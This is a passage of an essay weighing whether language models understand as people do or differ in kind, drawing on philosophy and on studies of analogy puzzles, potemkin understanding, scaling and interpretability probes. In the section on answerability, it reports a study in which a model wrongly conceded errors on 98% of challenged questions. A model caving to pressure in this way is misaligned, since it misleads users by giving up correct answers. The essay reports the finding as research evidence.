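Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training can connect a network's internal states to the world. On their account, a state represents something if it carries information about it and if evolution, learning or training selected the state for carrying that information. Smoke carries information about fire without representing it, since nothing selected smoke for that purpose. Selection also explains how a representation can be wrong. Some nerve cells in the visual system evolved to detect edges, so they misrepresent the scene if they fire when there is no edge.

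Text carries information about the world because the people who wrote it live in it. When developers train a model to be accurate, internal states that help it give true answers survive because of the information they carry. Training on prediction alone may sometimes have the same effect, particularly in board games. Othello-GPT's internal board seems to be an example, since it helped the network predict legal moves.

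This reply is easier to test than the one about community, because researchers can examine how a state arises in training and what the network uses it for. But Coelho Mollo and Millière say that representing something probably isn't enough to understand it. That seems right, since nobody thinks that a nerve cell that represents edges also understands them.

### Cameras, microphones and robot bodies

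On Bender and Koller's view, training on images or interaction could make a large difference, because it can link words to things outside language. Searle thinks it makes no difference. If a robot's camera sent its signals into his room, they would reach him as more meaningless symbols, and his replies could move the robot's legs without his knowing there was a robot.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that cameras or bodies are enough, but for a different reason. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear, say and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of each recording. The network would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the sound of a kick. But this only links representations to each other, and we would still need to explain how any of them came to be about football. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*,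 Cojocariu (2026) believes they haven't solved this problem but agrees that only a connection to things in the world is relevant to it.

The recordings would still contain far more information about the world than text does. For example, a network trained on recordings of thunder has more information about it than one trained only on text about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat this as a difference in degree, with text, captioned images and full recordings at different points on the same scale.

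In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and movements together. Training preserves some of these systems' internal states because they help the robot act successfully. This connects those states to the world more clearly than adding a camera to a finished language model would. A model rewarded when its code works has a similar connection, but only to a small part of the world.

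### Being answerable for what one says

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued in 1956 that when we say someone knows something, we are treating her as able to justify what she says, not just describing her state of mind. His example is an assistant in a tie shop who learns that some ties look green under electric light but are blue in daylight. To report a tie's colour properly, the assistant has to know when his eyes are reliable. Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas, contrasts such a person with a parrot trained to say "red" when it sees something red. The parrot may be equally reliable, but it doesn't know that whatever is red is coloured and isn't green.

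Applied to networks, the argument runs:

1. To understand a claim, one must be answerable for it, which means accepting what follows from it and defending or withdrawing it when someone objects.
2. Producing correct claims, however reliably, doesn't make a system answerable for them.
3. Networks only produce claims.
4. So networks don't understand them.

Premise 2 is plausible, as the parrot shows, but premise 3 is in doubt. The philosopher Ryan Simonelli, who follows Brandom, argues in *Sapience without Sentience* that having a concept means mastering the inferences that involve it. Text is full of inferences, so he thinks a model could in principle learn every concept from text alone, even without feelings. Beckmann and Queloz mention a still weaker requirement, on which a system's use of a concept can be correct or incorrect as long as other people can assess it. Language models plausibly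 meet that requirement already.

In a 2023 study, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked models factual questions and then challenged their answers. One early model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A system that abandons nearly every claim under mild pressure isn't defending any of them. But people also give in to pressure. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants went along with a group's obviously wrong judgements about the lengths of lines roughly a third of the time. Steadiness under challenge is therefore a matter of degree, and nothing about neural networks in general rules it out.

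A defender of the argument might say that real answerability also requires lasting responsibility. We can remind a colleague next year of what she promised today and think less of her if she breaks her word. Many chatbots don't remember earlier conversations, and we hold their developers responsible for the chatbots' mistakes. Better memory could fix the forgetting, but responsibility depends partly on whom we decide to blame, so an experiment can't settle it.

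### Reason as an addition or a transformation

In *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2016), Matthew Boyle defends a transformative view, on which reason changes what it is for a person to perceive or want something. A dog that sees rain may run indoors, while a person can also cite the rain as a reason for staying in, or wonder whether it is only a neighbour's sprinkler. On what Boyle calls an additive theory, which he rejects, the person has the same sort of perception as the dog, plus an ability to reason about what she perceives.

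Boyle's main objection to additive theories is that they split the mind in two. If a person's perception works just as a dog's does, it can influence her reasoning from outside, but it is hard to see how what she perceives could be her reason for believing something. He thinks this resembles the old problem of explaining how an immaterial soul could interact with a body.

His view is about people and other animals, but it suggests an argument about networks:

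1. What kind of ability something is depends on its place in the whole mind, and not only on the results it produces.
2. In people, responding to reasons shapes every mental ability.
3. A network could produce the same results without having a mind of that sort.
4. So equal performance doesn't show that a network and a person have the same kind of ability.

On an additive theory, a person and a network that recognise faces equally well can share that ability, and we can then ask what else the person has. If they match in everything, no difference is left. On the transformative view, they may share only a level of success, because the person's recognition is part of how she thinks and justifies her beliefs. Matching more abilities wouldn't rule out this difference, since each ability could differ in the same way.

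A defender of the additive view can reply that parts often work in much the same way in very different wholes. For example, the visual cells that detect edges seem to do much the same job in monkeys and people.

Even if Boyle is right, the argument shows only that a network could perform as well as a person and still differ in kind. Showing that networks do differ in kind would require evidence that reasons don't shape their abilities as they shape ours. Researchers could test this, for example, by telling a model that the lighting in a photograph is misleading, then checking whether it revises its report of a tie's colour, the conclusions it drew from that report and what it looks for next. If reasons did shape all the model's abilities, the transformative view would support classing it with people. The transformation could also have occurred when a gradual change passed a threshold, so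 it needn't be a radical difference in Adler's sense.

### Caring about the answer

Haugeland rejected Searle's argument, but he had complained in 1979 that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." One of his examples is a folk tale in which Khoja sees the moon in a well and tries to rescue it with a hook on a rope. The hook catches on a rock, and when he pulls it loose he falls on his back, sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. Haugeland thought that readers understand such a story by drawing on their sense of what it is like to be a person with pride to lose.

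In later work Haugeland connected caring with knowledge. A chess player who sees a rook move diagonally will insist that she misread the position or that someone broke the rules, rather than simply record the move. Scientists likewise have to reject results that their theories rule out, and be prepared to give up a theory if such results persist. Haugeland argues, roughly, that understanding requires this sort of commitment to getting things right, and that computers don't understand because they lack it.

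If commitment means a pattern of behaviour, networks can have it to some degree. Researchers can check whether an agent notices impossible results, looks for the cause and gives up an answer that would have earned it a reward. A sceptic will say that the agent only does what its developers rewarded, and that only the developers care. But parents and teachers also reward children for honesty and careful work, and we don't conclude that the resulting commitment belongs only to the adults. If caring has to be felt, Haugeland's argument depends on whether networks have experiences.

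### Whether understanding has to be felt

Mitchell and Krakauer describe the argument from experience using a tickle. People know what the word means because they have bodies that can feel one, whereas a language model can only connect it with other words. The philosopher Cheryl Chen, quoted by Harvard University, similarly thinks that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world. We assume that someone who says it is raining has felt rain on her skin. As a general argument:

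1. Understanding something requires having had certain experiences.
2. Networks have no experiences.
3. So networks understand nothing.

The first premise is most convincing for sensations. Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary who learns every physical fact about colour vision while confined to a black-and-white room. Many people think she would learn something new when she first saw red. But Mary already understands a great deal about optics and the brain before then, so the example doesn't support the claim that all understanding requires sensation. It is also unclear which sensation someone would need to understand prime numbers.

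Studies of people who lack an experience suggest that it often isn't necessary for understanding, even where it seems most relevant. In 1978 Gloria Marmor asked people to judge how similar colours were, using only the colours' names. Those who had been blind from early in life arranged the colours in much the same circle as sighted people. In a 2006 study, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested 12 people who had never been able to feel pain. They recognised pain in faces about as well as other people did, but underestimated how much injuries described to them would hurt. They seem to have understood pain, though less well in some respects.

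Chen and colleagues report that philosophers tended to dismiss the idea that understanding requires consciousness, but that some now think it requires the conscious experience of imagining. People often answer "what if" questions by picturing the alternatives. But some people, including Ed Catmull, a pioneer of computer animation, can't form mental images. They show that understanding doesn't require mental pictures, but they don't refute the proposal, because they may still imagine consciously in other ways.

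The second premise is difficult to test, because a model that has read many descriptions of feelings can talk about them whether or not it has any. If the premise is true of today's networks, they may lack one kind of understanding of tickles and pain altogether. That would be a difference in kind, but it wouldn't affect their understanding of physics or arithmetic, and it wouldn't apply to a network that had feelings.

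## What evidence would count for each side

Experiments can't settle some arguments about meaning and experience, but researchers can test most other claims that networks differ from people in kind. A network's failure on a test supports such a claim only if the network failed because it lacked the ability being tested.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does on a given occasion, from competence, the underlying ability. A student can pass an exam by cheating, or know the subject well and fail because she is nervous. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence so that machines can have it too, as the capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions. They complain that when a model does well, researchers ask whether it used a shortcut, but when it does badly,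 few ask whether something about the test got in its way.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the related mistake of judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of what people can do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of requiring near-perfect grammar from a network before crediting it with competence, while dismissing people's grammatical mistakes as slips. The opposite mistake is anthropomorphism, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as reading human tendencies into a model's output too easily.

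Unequal test conditions can hide a model's ability. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had seen only the sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had seen.

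How a model is tested also affects how much it appears to know. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked models which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability, and this often revealed more knowledge of grammar than asking did. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating these probabilities as a model's competence and its answers as its performance.

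Some models also need to reason before answering to be reliably accurate. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time when they had to answer without reasoning and 99.3% when they could reason at length.

Test conditions can also make an ability appear where there is none. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) re-examined a test in which GPT-4 read a story and chose which of two others had the same pattern of causes. GPT-4 was right 89% of the time when the correct story came first but only 61% when it came second. The correct story also tended to match the original sentence by sentence, so a model could often choose it without comparing causes.

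A defender of networks can always explain a failure by saying that some obstacle hid the ability, but this explanation is convincing only if the score rises when someone removes the obstacle without supplying the ability itself. Lampinen's examples meet this condition reasonably well, because a few sample sentences are hardly enough to teach a model English grammar.

### Alphabets in the wrong order

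If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people say *i j k m*. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 students on most types of these puzzles. Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might be repeating its training data, and tried the puzzles with a rearranged alphabet.

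Lewis and Mitchell did this on a larger scale. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and always showed the new order. If *u* and *b* have swapped places, *a u c d* changes to *a u c e*. They gave 14 problems each to 263 people, and tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models' scores dropped sharply when the alphabet changed, especially with symbols.

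Lewis and Mitchell also used grids of digits with a blank for the solver to fill in. The blank was originally always in the bottom right corner, so they moved it.

| Problem | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, simplest type, all alphabets | 75% | 45% |
| Letter strings with three further complications | 26% | 20% |
| Digit grids, blank in the last cell | 72% | 81% |
| Digit grids, blank in a random cell | 77% | 48% |
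| Digit grids with symbols instead of digits | 70% | 79% |

Mitchell takes such results seriously because she thinks the core of understanding is "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation", as she said at a scientific conference covered in Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the rearranged alphabets test counting. To find what comes after a letter in an unfamiliar order, a model may have to work out the letter's position in a list, and GPT-4 was bad at that. When GPT-4 could write and run code, which it used only to look up positions, it did about as well as people. Its mistakes were often sensible too, with 46% following a simpler rule that also fitted the example, compared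 with 39% of people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

The reply is good but incomplete. Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 reason in writing when it could run code, but told it to give only the answer when it couldn't, so the reasoning may have helped as much as the code. Lewis and Mitchell had also checked that their models could usually name the next letter in a rearranged alphabet. Counting also doesn't explain why GPT-4 did so badly when the blank moved, since it could always say where the blank was.

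A comparison with children gives the counting explanation some support. According to *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), models did worse than children on puzzles in unfamiliar alphabets, but they also struggled with the simpler task of naming the next or previous letter. If so, they were already having trouble with a step that comes before the analogy itself.

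All these models are now old, and there seems to be no published repeat on the leading models of 2026. If the obstacle was counting, today's models should find the puzzles easy, since they count letters almost perfectly when they can reason. Models still struggle with harder analogies. *ARCANA* (2026) tests whether a solver can apply an idea from a real object or physical process to a pattern on a grid. People solved these tasks reliably, and a range of language models did clearly worse. But some models solved several tasks they had failed once a procedure made them examine and revise their ideas, so part of this gap was also a matter of performance.

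### Right definitions, wrong uses

GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked whether the word rhymed, it answered correctly that it didn't. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that no person would give this combination of answers. They call this pattern potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

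Their argument starts from why exams work for people. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake. Let an interpretation *f* say, for every possible example, whether it falls under a concept, and let *f*₀ be the correct interpretation. A good exam is a small set of questions *S* such that, for every interpretation *f* that a person might have,

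if *f*(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*₀

Passing the exam shows that someone has understood the concept only if they would misunderstand it in the ways people do. If a network can misunderstand it in other ways, it can pass and still have the wrong interpretation.

To see how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had given a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met certain conditions, and 40% of the time to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of examples, where guessing would get half wrong. (The published figure for classification is 0.55, because the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would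 mean guessing.)

The models were also inconsistent. When GPT-4o classified examples and non-examples of concepts that it had generated itself, its labels conflicted with the intended ones 32% of the time. The rate was below 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason, but DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, failed more than half of the editing tasks.

The study's main weakness is that nobody measured how often people make these mistakes. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points this out and adds that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. A 1989 study by Shlomo Vinner and Tommy Dreyfus provides good evidence for this. Many college students who correctly defined what a mathematical function is ignored their definition when deciding whether particular examples were functions. This is the same kind of mistake, so a correct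 definition is not a reliable test of understanding in people either.

Some of the tasks were also harder than they sound. A model might have to invent a game with exactly three outcomes of a certain type and no repeated number, which many economists would want to do on paper. The psychology examples were posts from a Reddit forum, and the right answer was the majority view of three experts. Still, it is hard to imagine an adult who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme and hear that two words don't rhyme, but uses them as a rhyme anyway. The study makes it plausible that the models had some misunderstandings unlike people's, but it can't be used to work out how many.

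There seems to be no repeat of this study on the leading models of 2026 either. The nearest recent work is *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), on reasoning about what other people know. On a test called SimpleToM, a model might read that Mary buys a sealed tin of crisps with mould inside, then have to say whether she knows about the mould and predict what she will do. A version of Llama got 99.4% of the questions about mental states right but only 27.5% of those that required applying the answer. The gap was at least 21 percentage points for every model on this test. On a second test it was never more than 8.5 points, and on a third, a version of Qwen was better at applying than at recognising. Changing how the models approached the questions closed part of the gap. These results count against a general inability to apply concepts, which should not depend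 this much on the test.

### What an unhuman error shows

Some strange errors come from the form of a network's input. A language model receives a word as one or more tokens, not as a row of letters, so counting the letters is a bit like counting the letters in a word you know only by its number in a dictionary. You could do it if you had memorised the spelling, but a wrong count wouldn't mean you didn't understand the word.

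Other errors are less strange than they look, such as when networks sometimes label a meaningless pattern as an ordinary object. In 2019, Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people such images and asked them to guess which label a machine had chosen, and people usually guessed better than chance. People and networks had been answering different questions, because networks aren't asked what an image merely looks like.

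If networks understand as people do, only less well, people should make the same errors when they are hurried, distracted or very young, and the errors should disappear as networks improve. Many have disappeared. In *Historical run · GPT vs Opus · May 2026*, calvinnwq (2026) gave four models 94 short trick questions, such as altered riddles and problems that need physical common sense. Every run got 92 or 93 right, and each question was answered correctly in at least one run. This is one person's small test, and the models may have trained on similar riddles, but such questions used to be a standard way to expose models' failures.

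An error is better explained by a different mechanism if it occurs on a task that people find easy under any conditions. The network that could repeat a colour eight times but not nine is a good example. A tired person might lose count, but no one would find nine impossible just because they had only practised up to eight.

A network's mechanism can differ from a person's without being worse. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a network lacks real competence whenever it solves a problem differently from people. A network with a general method of addition that no person uses can still add. An error that people wouldn't make matters to the dispute when it shows that the network's method fails where a person who understood the problem would succeed.

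### Gaps that shrink and gaps that don't

A single test result can't show whether a gap will last, so it helps to compare networks of different sizes. Suppose the gap between people and a network with *N* weights follows the curve

gap = *c* + *a*/*N*ᵇ

where *a* and *b* are positive. As the network grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and leaves *c*. If *c* is zero, growth eventually closes the gap, which is what people who believe in a difference of degree would expect. If *c* is greater than zero, some of the gap remains at any size.

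These cases can be hard to tell apart. With each tenfold increase in size, one gap might shrink from 40 points to 20, 10 and 5, approaching zero, while another might shrink from 40 to 25, 17.5 and 13.75, approaching 10. If the scores are noisy, it might take several more sizes to see the difference.

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared the implicit knowledge of grammar shown in a model's probabilities with the knowledge shown in its answers to direct questions. In the languages with the most training text, the gap between the two nearly closed, falling from 0.228 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.038 in the largest. In languages with little or no training text, it stayed at about 0.04. It was small there only because the models had so little implicit knowledge of those languages that their answers could not fall far short of it,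 though on a graph it would look like a gap that never shrinks.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares what people and 21 language models associate with abstract concepts. The best model's associations had a correlation of about 0.37 with people's, while the estimated ceiling for agreement among people was about 0.97. Larger and generally stronger models were not reliably closer to people.

Someone who believes in a difference in kind should look for this sort of result. But it measures resemblance to people, and a system could associate justice with unusual things and still reason about it well. A difference that persists as models grow also shows only that one kind of growth doesn't remove it. Making models 10,000 times larger did little for their scores on ARC-AGI-1, but then training them to reason raised the scores within months.

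### Are sudden gains real?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed abilities that small language models lacked and larger ones had, and called them emergent. The smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, could hardly do three-digit addition, but accuracy jumped in the larger ones. Many people took this to mean that making models larger can produce new abilities without warning.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the suddenness often comes from the choice of measure. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is *p*⁵:

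| Accuracy per digit | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

A steady improvement in getting individual digits right looks like a leap if only complete answers count. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the leap largely disappeared. They also found that most of the reported leaps on one large collection of tests occurred under two measures, neither of which gives partial credit.

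This doesn't explain away every sudden gain. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their loss on ordinary text falls below a certain value, even under measures that give partial credit. Partial credit can also mislead. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) includes puzzles in which *b c d* changes to *a c d*. After two examples, a Gemma model got the letter that had to change right only 23.6% of the time but always got the unchanged last letter right, so a score based on the number of correct letters would give it credit for copying.

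A smooth measure and a sudden one can both be right if the difference between networks and people is what Adler calls superficial, so the dispute over which to trust matters less to the question of kind or degree than it seems to. As ice is heated, its temperature rises steadily, but it starts to flow only at its melting point, and both observations are accurate. The modular addition network's circuit also formed gradually before its score jumped. Showing that there is no threshold at all would require a measure of understanding itself, such as how many "what if" questions a model can answer, that rises steadily from the smallest networks to the largest.

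### Evidence from inside a network

Tests of behaviour can't distinguish systems that give the same answers by different methods, so researchers also look inside the systems. To test whether a model represents truth, for example, they record its activity while it processes many sentences, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", and train a probe on that activity to tell the true sentences from the false ones. If the probe works on new sentences, something in the activity correlates with truth.

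A probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting something else. Friedman and Duede (2026) point out in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that it might be picking up what experts widely believe, which coincides with truth in nearly every test sentence. One early probe worked well on affirmative sentences but failed on sentences with a negation. A probe may also learn part of the distinction from its own training instead of reading it from the network. John Hewitt and Percy Liang found in 2019 that probes could learn fairly well to give words arbitrary labels, which the network had no reason to represent.

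A probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Friedman and Duede therefore discuss a list of conditions under which an internal state counts as a belief only if it guides what the system does. Under these conditions, the state must also usually be true, fit with the system's other beliefs and work the same way across many subjects.

Editing Othello-GPT's board showed that the network used it, and *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* describes a similar test for letter strings. The researchers take two prompts that start with the same letters, but the first calls for the next letter of the alphabet and the second for the previous letter. They copy the activity of one part of the network from the first prompt into the second. If the network then follows the first prompt's rule, that part carries the rule and the network uses it.

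Such edits are much better evidence than probes, but they show only that a network uses a state in the cases tested. Friedman and Duede argue that we also need to look at behaviour across many situations. A lawyer may act in court as though her client were innocent without believing it, and we find out whether she believes it by watching what she does when more is at stake or when she is at home. A network might similarly use a rule in puzzles and ignore it elsewhere, as the Othello networks made poor use of their boards in new tasks. Evidence for a difference of degree would be strongest if editing one state correctly changed a model's answers in puzzles, stories and calculations that were new to it.

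### Rediscovering a theory

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested giving a system everything written up to 1900 and seeing whether it comes up with relativity. If it did, it could not have found the theory in what it had read.

People have started to build such models. According to AI Productivity, a developer named Hla trained one with 3.3 billion weights on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, followed by some 2,600 physics texts by Newton, Maxwell and others. He then showed it the experimental results that had led physicists to quantum theory. No model trained in this way is known to have derived quantum theory or relativity. This is weak evidence about networks in general, because Hla's model was trained on less than a six-hundredth of the text used for Llama 3 and had far fewer weights than a leading model.

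A success would be hard to interpret too, because a misdated book or a modern introduction to an old one can leak later knowledge into the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for leaks with questions about 2,344 historical events. If a model can answer questions about events after its cutoff, it must have seen later text. Failing to answer them is evidence against a leak only if the model can recall events from before the cutoff, since it may otherwise just be bad at recalling events.

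Another method is to measure surprisal, or how improbable a text is according to the model. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese trained on writing from before 1840. Such a model should show higher surprisal for accounts of later events than for accounts of earlier ones. But an older GPT-2 model also showed relatively higher surprisal for the later events, by 9%, although its training text included the work used for the test. So higher surprisal doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on accounts of later events.

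Selecting the experiments that led to quantum theory also gives away part of the discovery, because physicists in 1900 had to notice which of many odd results mattered. ARIA's *Can an AI scientist really discover knowledge* proposes using imaginary worlds instead of historical cases. Researchers invent a world's hidden rules and give the model fictitious instruments to investigate it. The training text can't contain anything about such a world, though its rules may be much simpler than those of physics.

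A network's failure to discover relativity should not count as evidence that networks lack something people have, because nearly every physicist in 1904 had also failed to discover it, and they understood physics. For a fair comparison, researchers would give people the same materials as the network and count how many succeed.

The AI-generated proofs of 2026 avoid the problem of leaks more simply, because nobody had proved those results before. At least in mathematics, they are better evidence of discovery than a rediscovery would be. But they mostly settled questions people had already asked, while relativity required Einstein to rethink what time is. Deutsch would also still want an explanation of how the systems arrived at their answers.

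### The evidence on each claim

The table lists the evidence on each of the four claims people may be making when they say that networks differ from us in kind.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have an ability that networks lack altogether | Every network fails at something nearly all people can do, even after researchers remove obstacles such as missing instructions | One network does it reliably in cases unlike its training examples | Mostly against: networks now hold conversations, as Adler required, and work out unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. Far analogies, as in *ARCANA*, are still open |
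| Networks have not crossed a threshold that people have crossed | Something inside networks grows gradually and explains a sudden change in what they can do | Understanding itself improves steadily, with no break | Good for single abilities, such as modular addition. None yet for understanding as a whole |
| Networks use a different mechanism | Edits reveal methods that people don't use, or networks make errors that people never make, even when hurried | Networks and people share internal steps as well as errors | Good for some tasks, such as Claude's mental arithmetic. It doesn't show that networks lack understanding |
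| More training of the same sort would never be enough | A gap stays constant over a wide range of sizes, and a theory explains why | The gap closes with that sort of training alone | For purely passive data, a theorem supports it on some causal questions, and the orbit network is a possible example. For all training that adjusts weights, there is no good evidence |
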